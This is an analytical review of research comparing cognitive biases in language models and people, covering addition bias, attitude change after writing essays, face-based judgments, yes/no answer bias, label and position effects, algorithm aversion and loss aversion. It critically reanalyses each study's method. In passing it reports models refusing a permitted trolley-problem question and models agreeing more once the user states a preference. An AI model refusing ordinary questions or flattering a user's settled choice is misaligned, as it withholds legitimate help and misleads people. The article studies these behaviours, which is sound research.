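People often try to improve things by adding to them and overlook what they could take away. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, compared this addition bias in people, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. One task was to make a pattern of filled squares on a 16-square grid symmetrical in as few changes as possible. The other was to revise a summary of a newspaper article, making it longer or shorter by a certain number of words.

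Overall, 57% of 588 people added squares or words, compared with 71% of GPT-4's answers. In a second study, 54% of 751 people did so, compared with 96% of GPT-4o's answers. The human and model figures are directly comparable because both are percentages of answers that added something.

Uhler and colleagues also varied how efficient removal was. Some grids needed the same number of changes whether one added or removed squares, while others needed fewer if one removed them. In some versions of the summary task, people could satisfy the rule by cutting six words or adding 18. The table gives the percentage of answers that added something.

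| Model tested | Task | People, equal effort | People, removal easier | Model, equal effort | Model, removal easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Grid | 66% | 29% | 54% | 69% |
| GPT-4 | Summary | 57% | 39% | 78% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | Grid | 69% | 40% | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | Summary | 63% | 50% | 99% | 94% |

When removal was easier, people switched to it, but GPT-4 added more often, even though removal was the sensible choice. On the grids where adding and removing took equal effort, GPT-4 added less often than people did, so it didn't exaggerate the bias everywhere.

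GPT-4 also failed at the tasks almost every time, making the grid symmetrical in less than 4% of its answers, whereas people succeeded at least 80% of the time. A failed attempt is weak evidence of which solution a model prefers, since the model may not have understood what either solution would involve.

GPT-4o provides better evidence. It usually described its changes in words and also drew the finished grid, and the drawings were correct in 61% to 73% of cases. When adding and removing squares took equal effort, GPT-4o added squares in 96% of its correct answers, compared with 69% for people. When removing was easier, it still added squares 95% of the time, compared with 29% for people. On the grid task at least, GPT-4o strongly exaggerated the human bias even when it solved the problem.

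In the summary task, GPT-4o followed the length rule in less than 9% of its answers. It may have written a fuller summary without tracking the word count. That would still be a tendency to add, but not a considered choice between adding and removing.

### Convinced by its own essay

People who agree to argue for a position they don't hold often come to like it more. Psychologists usually find this effect when people believe they chose to make the argument, and find little or no change when someone ordered them to. One explanation is that people feel uncomfortable when their behaviour contradicts their opinions, so they change their opinions.

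Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, adapted this experiment for GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay on the normal distribution, and then rated Putin on four seven-point scales. In the free-choice condition, the researchers said it could take either side on Putin but that an essay for one side would be more useful to them. In the other condition, they told it which side to take. Before the ratings, they asked the model to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge.

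The table shows the results of 900 runs. The researchers combined the four ratings and rescaled them so that all the scores together have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.)

| Condition | After a positive essay | After a negative essay | Difference | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No choice | +0.846 | −0.913 | 1.759 | 3.229 |
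| Apparent free choice | +1.241 | −1.081 | 2.322 | 4.179 |

Cohen's *d* measures effect size, and many researchers treat 0.8 as large. Lehr and colleagues describe their values as enormous and say that experiments on people don't produce effects of this size. They didn't run their experiment on people, so they are comparing their values with earlier research on other topics.

GPT-4o's ratings changed a lot even without a choice, which is unusual in people. This part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. Language models predict text from the text before it, so several hundred words of praise make further praise more likely. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it doesn't explain why the apparent choice made the effect larger. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the essays, and found that differences in quality or in positivity towards Putin didn't account for the effect of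 choice.

The choice made the difference between the two essays about a third larger. In people, choice often determines whether there is any effect. GPT-4o's attitude may therefore have changed more overall than people's do, while the change depended less on choice. Its response to choice resembles choice-supportive bias.

### How less variation looks like more bias

The large values of Cohen's *d* are partly a product of how researchers calculate it:

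d = (M₁ − M₂)/SD

Here M₁ and M₂ are the average ratings in the two conditions, and SD is the standard deviation within each condition. Suppose that writing an essay raises the average rating by one point, both in a group of people and in a model. If the people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, *d* is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If the model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, *d* is 1/0.4, or 2.5. The model's effect looks almost four times as large, even though both averages rose by the same amount.

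This is likely to happen whenever researchers compare one model with many people. People disagree about Putin, know different things about him and use rating scales differently. Repeated calls to one model are more like asking one person the same question many times and erasing their memory after each answer. Most of the variation in the model's answers comes from randomness in how it generates text, which researchers can adjust. If they reduced the randomness and the average shift stayed the same, *d* would rise.

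Estimating how much of an effect comes from low variation requires the shift in the original units. According to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, a news article on the essay study, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher, and his impact on Russia two points higher, after freely choosing the positive essay than after choosing the negative one. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, these shifts would give a *d* of 1.0 to 1.3, about a quarter to a third of the published *d* of 4.179.

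That would still be a large effect, and Lehr says that 600 words don't usually change people's opinion of a public figure so much. GPT-4o therefore plausibly exaggerates the human tendency, but confirming this would require giving people the same test. The evidence for the effect of apparent choice is stronger, because it comes from comparing GPT-4o with itself, and the model's ratings varied about equally in the two conditions.

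The studies of omission bias and addition bias reduce this problem, but don't remove it, by reporting percentages of choices instead of dividing by a standard deviation. A model with a slight preference for adding might add nearly every time if its answers contain little randomness, while a group of people with the same average preference would give mixed answers. A figure of 96% therefore shows what a user will usually get, but not how strong the preference is. GPT-4o's preference for adding squares was probably more than slight, however, since making removal easier had no effect on it.

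### Competent-looking faces

People judge strangers' competence and trustworthiness from their faces, although these judgments have little or no basis in fact. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) showed GPT-4o pairs of computer-generated faces and asked which person was more competent or more incompetent. Earlier researchers had altered the faces so that each pair differed by a known amount in features that people associate with competence.

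In 87.8% of cases, GPT-4o made the choice that human ratings would predict, compared with an estimated 62.7% for people. The rate was higher for newer models, at 89.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94.3% for GPT-5 and 95.7% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

The human figure is an estimate because people in the earlier research rated faces one at a time on a nine-point scale. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji converted those ratings into choices using Louis Thurstone's method, which divides the average difference between two faces by the variation in the ratings. The more people disagree, the closer the estimate comes to 50%, so low variation can make a model look more biased here too. By a rough calculation, the same average difference between faces would produce 88% instead of 63% if the ratings varied about 3.6 times less.

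Less variation can't explain the whole difference, however. The table separates the most similar pairs from the most different ones.

| Difference between the faces | People (estimated) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 60.4% | 70.0% |
| Largest | 64.0% | 98.0% |

If GPT-4o responded to the faces as people do but with less variation, its 70% for similar faces would imply about 76% for the most different ones. Its actual figure was 98%, which suggests that it responded more strongly to large differences than people do. The average ratings support this. People often rated the faces with the most extreme features as less competent than more moderate ones, but GPT-4o consistently rated the extreme faces as the most competent.

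Another comparison in the study is much less informative. When GPT-4o rated faces one at a time, the features associated with competence explained 81% of the variance in its ratings, compared with 3.6% in people's. The variance in people's ratings includes their disagreements with each other, so the human figure would be low even if the features affected the average person's ratings as much as the model's. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji call their numbers demonstrations rather than precise comparisons, and leave open how much of the difference comes from GPT-4o's answers being more uniform.

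They also asked the models whom to hire as a university president, whose startup to invest in and who should manage a retirement portfolio, again from faces alone. GPT-4o recommended the more competent-looking person 75% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash Preview 87%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 89% and GPT-5 97%. The researchers have no human figures for these decisions. They told the models to rely on their instincts when uncertain, which may have discouraged the models from refusing to choose.

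## Is the tendency to answer "no" a judgment or an effect of the question's form?

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement a question contains. Some of those who agree that courts are too lenient would also agree that courts are too harsh. Psychologists call this acquiescence bias and estimate it at around 10%. Language models often lean towards "no" instead, as they did in Cheung and colleagues' moral dilemmas.

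Experiments show that the form of the question produces much of the tendency to answer "no", even though the tendency looks like a reversed bias. These experiments separate the content of the question from other possible causes: a model may favour the word "no" or the last option in the phrase "yes or no", or it may be declining to answer. Newer models sometimes tend to answer "yes" instead.

### Do models disagree where people agree?

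Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models 7,595 questions from nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. For most of the questions, the model has to classify a passage from a legal document, for example whether a contract clause limits a party's liability. A neutral version offers two named options, such as "Cap" and "Uncapped". Other versions turn the first option into a yes/no question, or use the wording "Do you agree that...?" or "Do you disagree that...?"

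In English, every model said "no" to the plain yes/no question more often than it had chosen the second option, by 31% to 203%. A model with the human bias would instead have said "yes" more often than it had chosen the first option. Braun reports that "no" also became more common in four of the five models when he asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then means agreement. He concludes that models tend to answer with the word "no" whatever it means, which is neither the human bias nor its opposite.

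The table gives his English results as percentages of each model's answers. The last column shows how often each model would answer "no" to "Do you disagree?" if it were consistent with its own neutral answers.

| Model | Second option, neutral question | "No" to plain yes/no question | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | "No" if consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 41% | 86% |
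| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 22% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 47% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 8% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 43% | 63% |

These figures don't support Braun's conclusion. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option in 86% of its neutral answers, so it should have said "no" 86% of the time when asked whether it disagreed. It did so only 41% of the time. Braun counts this as an increase because he compares it with the 14% of neutral answers that favoured the second option, but when the question asks about disagreement, "yes" is the answer that matches the second option. All five models said "no" less often than would be consistent with their neutral answers. They seem to have rejected the statement more often whether that meant answering "yes" or "no", which would be a real reversal of acquiescence.

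That reading is also uncertain, because Braun's results for individual tasks don't add up to the totals in his main table. The "yes" and "no" counts for the "disagree" question may be swapped in that table. If so, four of the models still said "no" slightly or much less often than consistency requires, but Llama 3.3 70B said it far more often.

The neutral question is also a poor baseline because it always listed the same option first. Llama 3.1 8B answered "Cap" for 1,241 of 1,246 liability clauses, although only half contained a cap. When Braun asked a plain yes/no question instead, the model's accuracy on these clauses rose from 50% to 80%, so many of its additional "no" answers corrected earlier errors.

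Braun used only legal texts and one prompt for each version of a task, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish. In German, the plain yes/no question more than tripled how often Mistral chose the second option but reduced how often GPT-4o chose it by a quarter.

### Three things in one answer

When a model answers "no" to "Do you approve? Answer yes or no", it rejects a proposal, uses the word "no" and picks the last option. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) varied these three things separately. The study collected 1.35 million answers to 20 moral dilemmas, nearly all from the materials of Cheung and colleagues, using ten recent models in 23 configurations with different reasoning settings. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer two about a vet.

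The method starts with a flip pair, two versions of a question that pose the same decision but swap one feature that shouldn't matter. Here, one version asks whether the model approves of a course of action and the other asks whether it opposes it. Let p₊ be the share of answers that favour the action when "yes" favours it, and p₋ the share that favour it when "no" does. Then:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

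The model's stance on the action is z, which runs from −1 (always against) to +1 (always for). Its bias toward an answer word is b, which is positive for "yes" and negative for "no".

Suppose a model says "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether it approves of an action, and "no" 90% of the time when asked whether it opposes it. Its stance is 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2, a mild preference for the action. Its bias is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, a strong tendency to answer "no". Someone who asked only the first question would conclude that the model was firmly against the action.

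A bias of b means that the share of "no" answers over the two questions together is (1 − b)/2, so a model with a bias of −0.6 answered "no" 80% of the time. A model with no bias answers "no" exactly half the time, because each "yes" to one question should come with a "no" to the other.

This b still combines the effect of the word with the effect of its position. Huang therefore repeated the pair with "no or yes" in place of "yes or no". The average of the two b values is the effect of the word, and half the difference between them is the effect of the position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had a b of −0.91 in the usual order, made up of −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position. These figures imply a b of about −0.49 in the reverse order. The model thus said "no" about 95% of the time when "no" came last and about 75% of the time when it came first.

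Finally, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels, as in "Answer A for yes or B for no". He varied the verb, the meaning of the labels and their order independently, then averaged over all the combinations. Huang calls any remaining tendency to affirm the question, whether it asks about approval or opposition, "verdict attachment".

### Claude's "no" and Luna's "yes"

The table shows three models with reasoning switched off. A positive position score is a pull towards the option that comes first.

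| Model | Yes/no bias | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models leaned strongly towards "no", but showed no reliable preference for rejecting things once Huang removed the word "no" and balanced the order. The size of Sonnet's bias is uncertain because only 43% of the planned sets of yes/no answers were complete and readable.

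Luna, a model from OpenAI, looked almost unbiased in the yes/no test, but with neutral labels it affirmed the question about 71% of the time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. This tendency also appeared with numbers and symbols as labels. Two configurations of Claude Sonnet 5 had verdict attachments of +0.26 and +0.32. This is in the same direction as human acquiescence and closer to it than anything Braun found.

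However, the result depends heavily on the wording. Huang reran the test on Luna with fully rewritten questions, which ask about one course of action and then its alternative instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, which could be due to chance.

Huang argues that an ordinary yes/no test can't reveal verdict attachment, but a model that tends to affirm whatever it is asked should say "yes" too often, and Luna didn't. A pull towards the word "no" could have hidden the effect, but when Huang used word-like labels, Luna's pull was in the opposite direction from Claude's. It seems more likely that the tendency appears mainly when a model has to say whether it opposes something and then translate its answer into a code.

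In Huang's study, all 23 configurations had at least one pull whose 95% interval excluded zero. Huang made many comparisons, so some of the small pulls are probably due to chance. After a stricter correction and the exclusion of very small effects, 20 configurations still had at least one pull.

### What reasoning changes

Reasoning reduced the largest word and position effects. With a thinking budget of 8,000 tokens, the yes/no bias shrank by 0.70 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, from −0.91 to about −0.21. It shrank by 0.31 in Haiku 4.5 and by 0.28 in Claude Opus 5.

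In other models, reasoning changed some biases but did not remove bias altogether. At maximum effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost stopped favouring the last option but still favoured "no". Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22, an improvement that the yes/no result alone would not have shown, because its yes/no bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every setting. In GPT-5.4 mini, low-effort reasoning created a bias towards "yes" of +0.19 where there had been almost none.

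Asking for more reasoning often did not change how much the model reasoned. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99% of its answers.

### Why the bias is largest in close calls

Form matters most when a model has no strong view. Huang describes the pattern with an equation:

p<sub>±</sub> = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here θ is the model's stance on a dilemma, measured separately with rating scales. The bias m is on the same scale as the stance, and s measures how gradually the answers change from one side to the other as the stance changes. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5.

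For Claude Haiku 4.5's word bias, m is about −0.42 and s is about 0.38. When the model's ratings of a dilemma are evenly balanced (θ = 0), the equation predicts that it favours the action 25% of the time when that means answering "yes" and 75% of the time when that means answering "no", a bias of −0.50. At θ = 0.72, the strongest support the model gave any action, the predictions are 69% and 95%, and the bias shrinks to −0.26.

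A small average bias may therefore mean only that the dilemmas were easy for the model. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning showed almost no word bias even though it was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, which is good evidence that the word has little influence on it. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, so its small average bias is much weaker evidence that the word has little influence.

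### Is there a judgment underneath?

If the question's form alone determined a model's answers, its answers in one format would not predict its answers in another. Huang compared measures from three formats. The first, θ, is based on ratings given in response to questions such as "How morally acceptable is it to...?", with varied scales, wordings and directions. The second, z, is the stance left after the pulls towards "yes" and "no" cancel. For the third, the model described in its own words what it would do, and two other models classified its decision.

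The models rarely avoided the decision. Both classifiers found the same clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 free-text answers, and they never assigned opposite choices to the same answer. Across the dilemmas, free-text decisions correlated with ratings at a median of r = 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match, and they correlated equally well with z.

Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said "no" to nearly everything, gave free-text answers that correlated with its ratings at 0.84. It distinguished between the dilemmas in much the same way in both formats, so it had a fairly stable judgment that its "no" answers mostly hid. But a correlation shows only that two measures rank the dilemmas similarly. A model could be more cautious about every dilemma in free text than in its ratings and still have a correlation of 0.87.

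### When a refusal looks like a "no"

When a model doesn't say "yes", it is sometimes refusing to answer. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-4o had seemed less willing than a reasoning model to sacrifice one person to save five. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards one. The original prompt was only "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" with a request for a yes or no.

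GPT-4o answered "yes" 14% of the time and "no" 17% of the time. It refused or gave no clear answer the other 69% of the time. When asked instead "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", it answered "yes" 99% of the time.

Himmelreich concludes that a request for personal advice had triggered safety refusals. But asking for advice isn't equivalent to asking whether an act is permissible, since one can think an act permissible without advising it. Another version allows a better comparison. In it, he still asked for advice but described the scenario in full instead of naming it, and GPT-4o said "yes" every time. The request for advice alone therefore can't have caused the refusals. Whatever did cause them, the low rate of "yes" answers didn't reflect a moral objection to pulling the lever.

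The footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person in front of it, gave a different result. GPT-4o said "no" at least 97% of the time in all four versions of the prompt, including one that listed the options as "No or Yes". This "no" does look like a judgment, because it persisted under every change to the prompt that had altered the model's answer about the lever.

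Even an identical prompt didn't always give the same result. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original lever question 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later, with the same model version.

### "This is the better choice, right?"

A question can also show which answer the user hopes for. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions with no clearly better option, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. It compared a neutral question, "Is Willow the better choice?", with two versions that end in a tag, "Willow is the better choice, right?" and "Willow is the better choice, maybe?"

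Parikh asked about both options in every decision, whereas Braun had turned only the first option into a statement. A model's preference for one name, or a constant preference for "yes" or "no", therefore cancels out when Parikh compares the three versions. He also tried two other ways of asking the neutral question. The table shows how often, on average, the models agreed.

| Neutral question | Neutral | With "right?" | With "maybe?" |
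|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Willow the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Willow?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

The models agreed least when the user sounded sure. With each wording, at least 102 models agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". Part of the gap may arise because "Willow is the better choice, maybe?" could mean only that Willow might be better, which is true of both names. That reading is less natural for "I should go with Willow, maybe?", where the gap was smaller but still 21 percentage points.

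With the first wording, the tag "right?" tended to raise agreement in older models and lower it in newer ones. It raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. It raised agreement by 7 points in Claude 3 Haiku and lowered it by 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. The effect also changed from positive to negative in Gemini, Grok and Qwen models, but not in DeepSeek models. Within model families, the correlation between release order and the effect of the tag was −0.50.

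When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, much of the older models' extra agreement disappeared, so that agreement was partly a tendency to say the word "yes". The newer models' resistance remained.

In conversation, a tag like "right?" invites agreement, so people would probably agree more after it. If they do, the newer models reverse a human tendency. But Parikh didn't test people, and the direction of the effect depends on which neutral question the tagged one is compared with. When the neutral question was "Should I go with Willow?", the tag lowered agreement in both old and new models, and release order no longer predicted the effect.

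This is because agreement with "right?" only partly follows the neutral rate. Within a model, when the neutral wording drew 10 points more agreement, the wording with the tag drew only about 6 points more. The tagged rate minus the neutral rate therefore became about 4 points more negative, although the model hadn't become any more resistant. Braun's comparison with a neutral question has the same weakness.

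The newer models were reacting to the way the user asked, and their response is unlikely to show independence from the user, the opposite of sycophancy. In another of Parikh's tests, the user wrote "I've settled on Willow. Is it the better choice?" Agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often after "right?" and 48 points more often after "I've settled on it", although both phrases reveal the same preference. A "no" in this test could also have been a refusal to choose between two names, so Parikh measured only how often the models agreed.

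### Labels that reverse a moral preference

Similar problems arise when a question offers two labelled options instead of "yes" and "no". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The original study inferred preferences from these choices, such as whether a model would rather save young or old people. Oh and Demberg first obtained nearly identical results with Llama 2 7B. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of the model's apparent preferences reversed.

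The model had mostly been choosing by label. It chose Case 1 slightly more often than Case 2, but when it gave a valid answer with the new labels, it almost always chose (B). This looked like a moral preference only because the original study had distributed the options unevenly. When the two cases differed in the number of people, choosing Case 1 saved more of them about 75% of the time. A model would therefore have seemed to value saving more lives if it always chose the first option, and fewer if it always chose the second.

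Oh and Demberg then balanced the options and tried 16 formats, which varied the labels, order, punctuation and minor wording. Llama 2 7B answered none of the scenarios the same way in all 16 formats, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B answered 12.6% of them the same way. This is a strict test, since a model that changes its answer only occasionally will usually fail it. The larger model changed an average of 16% of its answers when the options differed only in whether humans or pets would survive, and 70% when they differed only in gender. It seems to have had a real preference for saving humans over pets, but little or none between men and women.

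### Trusting the expert, betting on the algorithm

Format can also change which side a model favours even when the labels and their order are balanced. Many people show algorithm aversion, a tendency to trust a human's judgment over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 for this bias in two ways.

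First, they asked the models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks, including flying a plane and recommending music. All eight models gave the experts higher ratings, by an average of 5 to 31 points depending on the model. This matches the human bias, and the models tended to show it most strongly on the same tasks as people.

In the second test, the models saw ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the correct answers. One of the two had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The model then had to bet $100 on one of them for the next prediction. Because the expert was the better choice in half the trials, a model that followed the evidence would have bet on each equally often. Instead, the models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether an offender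 would reoffend. According to the researchers' statistical model, when the expert was clearly better, smaller models still bet on the algorithm about 68% of the time and larger models about 26%.

The order of the two candidates can't explain this, because the researchers randomised it. They also ran the test with two algorithms under different names and found no general preference for either. The human and algorithm labels therefore mattered, and they had opposite effects in the two tests.

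The ratings and the bets don't quite contradict each other, because the ratings concern experts and algorithms in general and the bets concern two particular records. Someone could trust cardiologists in general but bet against one who is usually wrong. But the evidence can't justify betting on the less accurate algorithm. People in the classic experiment avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, so the models' ratings look like the ordinary bias and their bets look like its reverse.

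Bo and colleagues repeated both tests in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average gap in trust almost disappeared, and only GPT-5's was statistically significant, in favour of the algorithm. The newer models were also much better at betting on the more accurate candidate. They still leaned slightly towards the algorithm when betting, although this could be due to chance. The mismatch between the two tests also reversed, with the newer models favouring the algorithm slightly more in their ratings than in their bets.

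### Which reversals could come from the question's form?

The answer depends on what each experiment kept constant. A model's fixed preference for a word, label or position can look like a judgment if the same answer always goes with it. The effect mostly cancels when researchers swap which answer goes with which word, label or position.

The question's form could explain much of the omission bias that Lee and colleagues report, since "no" always meant inaction in their test. It could also explain the reversal they found in Gemini 2.0 Flash, because a tendency to answer "yes" would have looked like a preference for action. Cheung and colleagues measured the preference for inaction separately from the preference for "no", so form is a much weaker explanation for their result.

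The apparent reversal of acquiescence is mostly an effect of the question's form. Claude Sonnet 4.5's "no" answers came from the word itself and its position, Luna leaned towards affirming, and the effect of "right?" changed direction depending on the neutral question.

Preferences for words or positions can't easily explain the reversals in classic decision biases. In Kraishan's framing test, the model rates both descriptions on the same seven-point scale, so a habit of choosing high or low numbers affects both ratings and cancels out. In his loss-aversion test, the sure gain and the gamble swap places, so a preference for the first or second option also cancels out. The doubts about those results concern the sign of the scores and the small number of items.

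The reversals of the disposition effect and status quo bias that Malberg and colleagues found are also fairly safe from this objection, because both tests include a swap of this kind. But the disposition test still lacks one check, because it always asks which asset to sell, and the models nearly always picked the loser. If they were only matching the negative word "sell" with a negative description, they would pick the winner when asked which asset to keep, but they would also do this if they really preferred to sell losers. A question that pairs the loser with a positive word, such as "Which asset would you buy more of?", would separate the two explanations better.

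The question's form also probably doesn't explain why GPT-4o tends to give up its answer after opposing advice. Kumaran and colleagues asked the same questions with the same options in every condition and changed only the advice, so a fixed preference for one option can't explain why opposing advice had such a large effect. But a tendency to repeat the most recently mentioned answer could have contributed to the effect. To test this, researchers could have the adviser mention both options and recommend the one it names first.

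## How much do models take from human text in pretraining?

Question format can't easily explain every reversal, such as models' preference for selling assets that have lost value, so some causes probably lie in training. The simplest explanation is that models pick up human biases from the text they are pretrained on. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, sum up this imitation account as "LLM see, LLM do". *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) hypothesizes that models acquired human biases in risky choices by acquiring human language.

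If models' biases come only from imitating human text, they should run in the same direction as human biases and be roughly the same size. In pretraining, a model does best when it gives each continuation the probability it has in similar text. If 60% of the people in such passages turn down a bet, the best prediction is a 60% chance that the next person does too.

Imitation could still produce an exaggerated bias if the text overrepresents the typical answer. Textbooks report that people think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but say little about the minority who answer correctly. A model trained on many such passages might make the mistake more often than people do. A model whose answers contain little randomness, as in the addition tasks, might also do so.

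Reversed biases are harder to explain as imitation of human text. Much of what people write about biases describes them as errors, but a model that learned to avoid an error would show no bias, not the opposite one. To produce a reversal, the text would have to recommend overcorrecting, as advice to cut one's losses might. With enough assumptions like this about the text, imitation could explain any result, so good evidence for it has to come from the training text itself or from base models.

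### Is models' loss aversion of human size?

Loss aversion is convenient for comparing the size of a bias in models and people because economists express it as a single number. The loss-aversion coefficient, λ, is the weight a person gives to a loss divided by the weight they give to a gain of the same size. Someone with a λ of 2 will risk losing $100 on a coin flip only if they could win at least $200. A λ of 1 means no loss aversion, and a λ below 1 means gains weigh more than losses.

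Yechiam and Tarabeih estimate λ by offering a series of coin flips that all win $6 on tails but lose a different amount on heads. Suppose a model accepts the bet when it could lose $4 but refuses when it could lose $5. Its limit lies somewhere between the two, so they average the two ratios of gain to loss:

λ = (6/5 + 6/4)/2 = 1.35

This method is coarse because the losses go up in whole dollars. A model that maximises expected value accepts a possible loss of $5 and has no preference at $6. If it refuses the $6 bet, its estimated λ is (6/6 + 6/5)/2 = 1.1, and if it accepts, (6/7 + 6/6)/2 = 0.93. GPT-4o averaged 1.09 when the prompt contained only the bets. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this very minor loss aversion, but a model with no loss aversion could get the same figure.

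Other estimates of loss aversion in models are also close to 1. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports values from 0.88 to 1.59 across nine models, with GPT-5 nano barely above 1. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports values of about 1 for the reasoning versions of Qwen3. These results are milder than Kraishan's, in which loss aversion was reversed on average, though not reliably across items.

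Whether models with a λ near 1 are less loss averse than people depends on which human estimate is used. They are much less loss averse by the classic estimate of 2.25, or by the average of 1.96 that a 2024 meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues found across 150 studies. Another meta-analysis, by Walasek and colleagues, found 1.31 across 17 studies. Yechiam and a colleague later reanalysed Brown's data and found 1.07 for bets with gains and losses of equal size in no particular order, which is about the same as the models' λ.

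The comparison is more informative about what models copy. Writing on loss aversion usually repeats that losses weigh about twice as much as gains, and the models have almost certainly seen that claim many times. If they simply copied the human behavior they had read about, their λ should be near 2. However, all of these models were trained further after pretraining, which could have lowered their λ.

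### Swapping the fine-tuning data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* separates the influence of pretraining from that of fine-tuning by training two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on the same two datasets, a method it calls cross-tuning. The datasets are Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and assistants, and Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks. Developers had already made a version of OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 and a version of T5 tuned on Flan. If biases come from the fine-tuning data, OLMo and T5 should have similar biases after training on the same dataset. If they come from pretraining, each model should keep its own biases whichever dataset it is trained on.

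The researchers repeated each combination with three random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training examples. This produced 12 models. They tested each model for 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues. The table shows average signed scores for five of the biases.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | +0.52 | +0.47 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
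| Hindsight bias | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Loss aversion | +0.19 | −0.09 | +0.17 | −0.02 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | +0.28 | −0.19 | +0.09 |

Framing effects, hindsight bias (seeing past events as more predictable than they were) and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) varied with the base model. Loss aversion and negativity bias (giving bad news extra weight) varied instead with the instruction data used for tuning. All six models tuned on Tulu-2 had positive loss-aversion scores, and five of the six tuned on Flan had negative ones. But a separate version of OLMo, which OLMo's developers had tuned on Tulu-2, scored −0.02, so even this pattern is uncertain.

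To compare whole profiles, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as coordinates and measured the distances between models. They calculated a silhouette score, which compares each model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. The score runs from −1 to +1, and a value near zero means the groups barely differ.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
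|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.18 | 1.33 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 | 0.028 |
| Chance | 1.25 | 1.27 | 0.014 |

Of the two real groupings, only the one by base model was statistically significant. Both were significant when the researchers used separate scores for each of the 200 scenarios per bias (0.066 for the base model and 0.034 for the instructions). They found a similar pattern in six models that other teams had made from Llama 2 and Mistral (0.096 and 0.014). But there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so no grouping could pass the usual 5% test.

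The researchers conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases. In their data, the base model mattered more than the choice between these two sets of instructions, but models with the same base grouped weakly. They were only 11% closer to each other than to the rest, and statisticians usually see little structure in a silhouette score below about 0.25. Random variation was also large. Three copies of OLMo tuned on Tulu-2, differing only in their seed, scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 on status quo bias. None of the 12 models went through preference tuning, which might change biases more than instruction tuning does.

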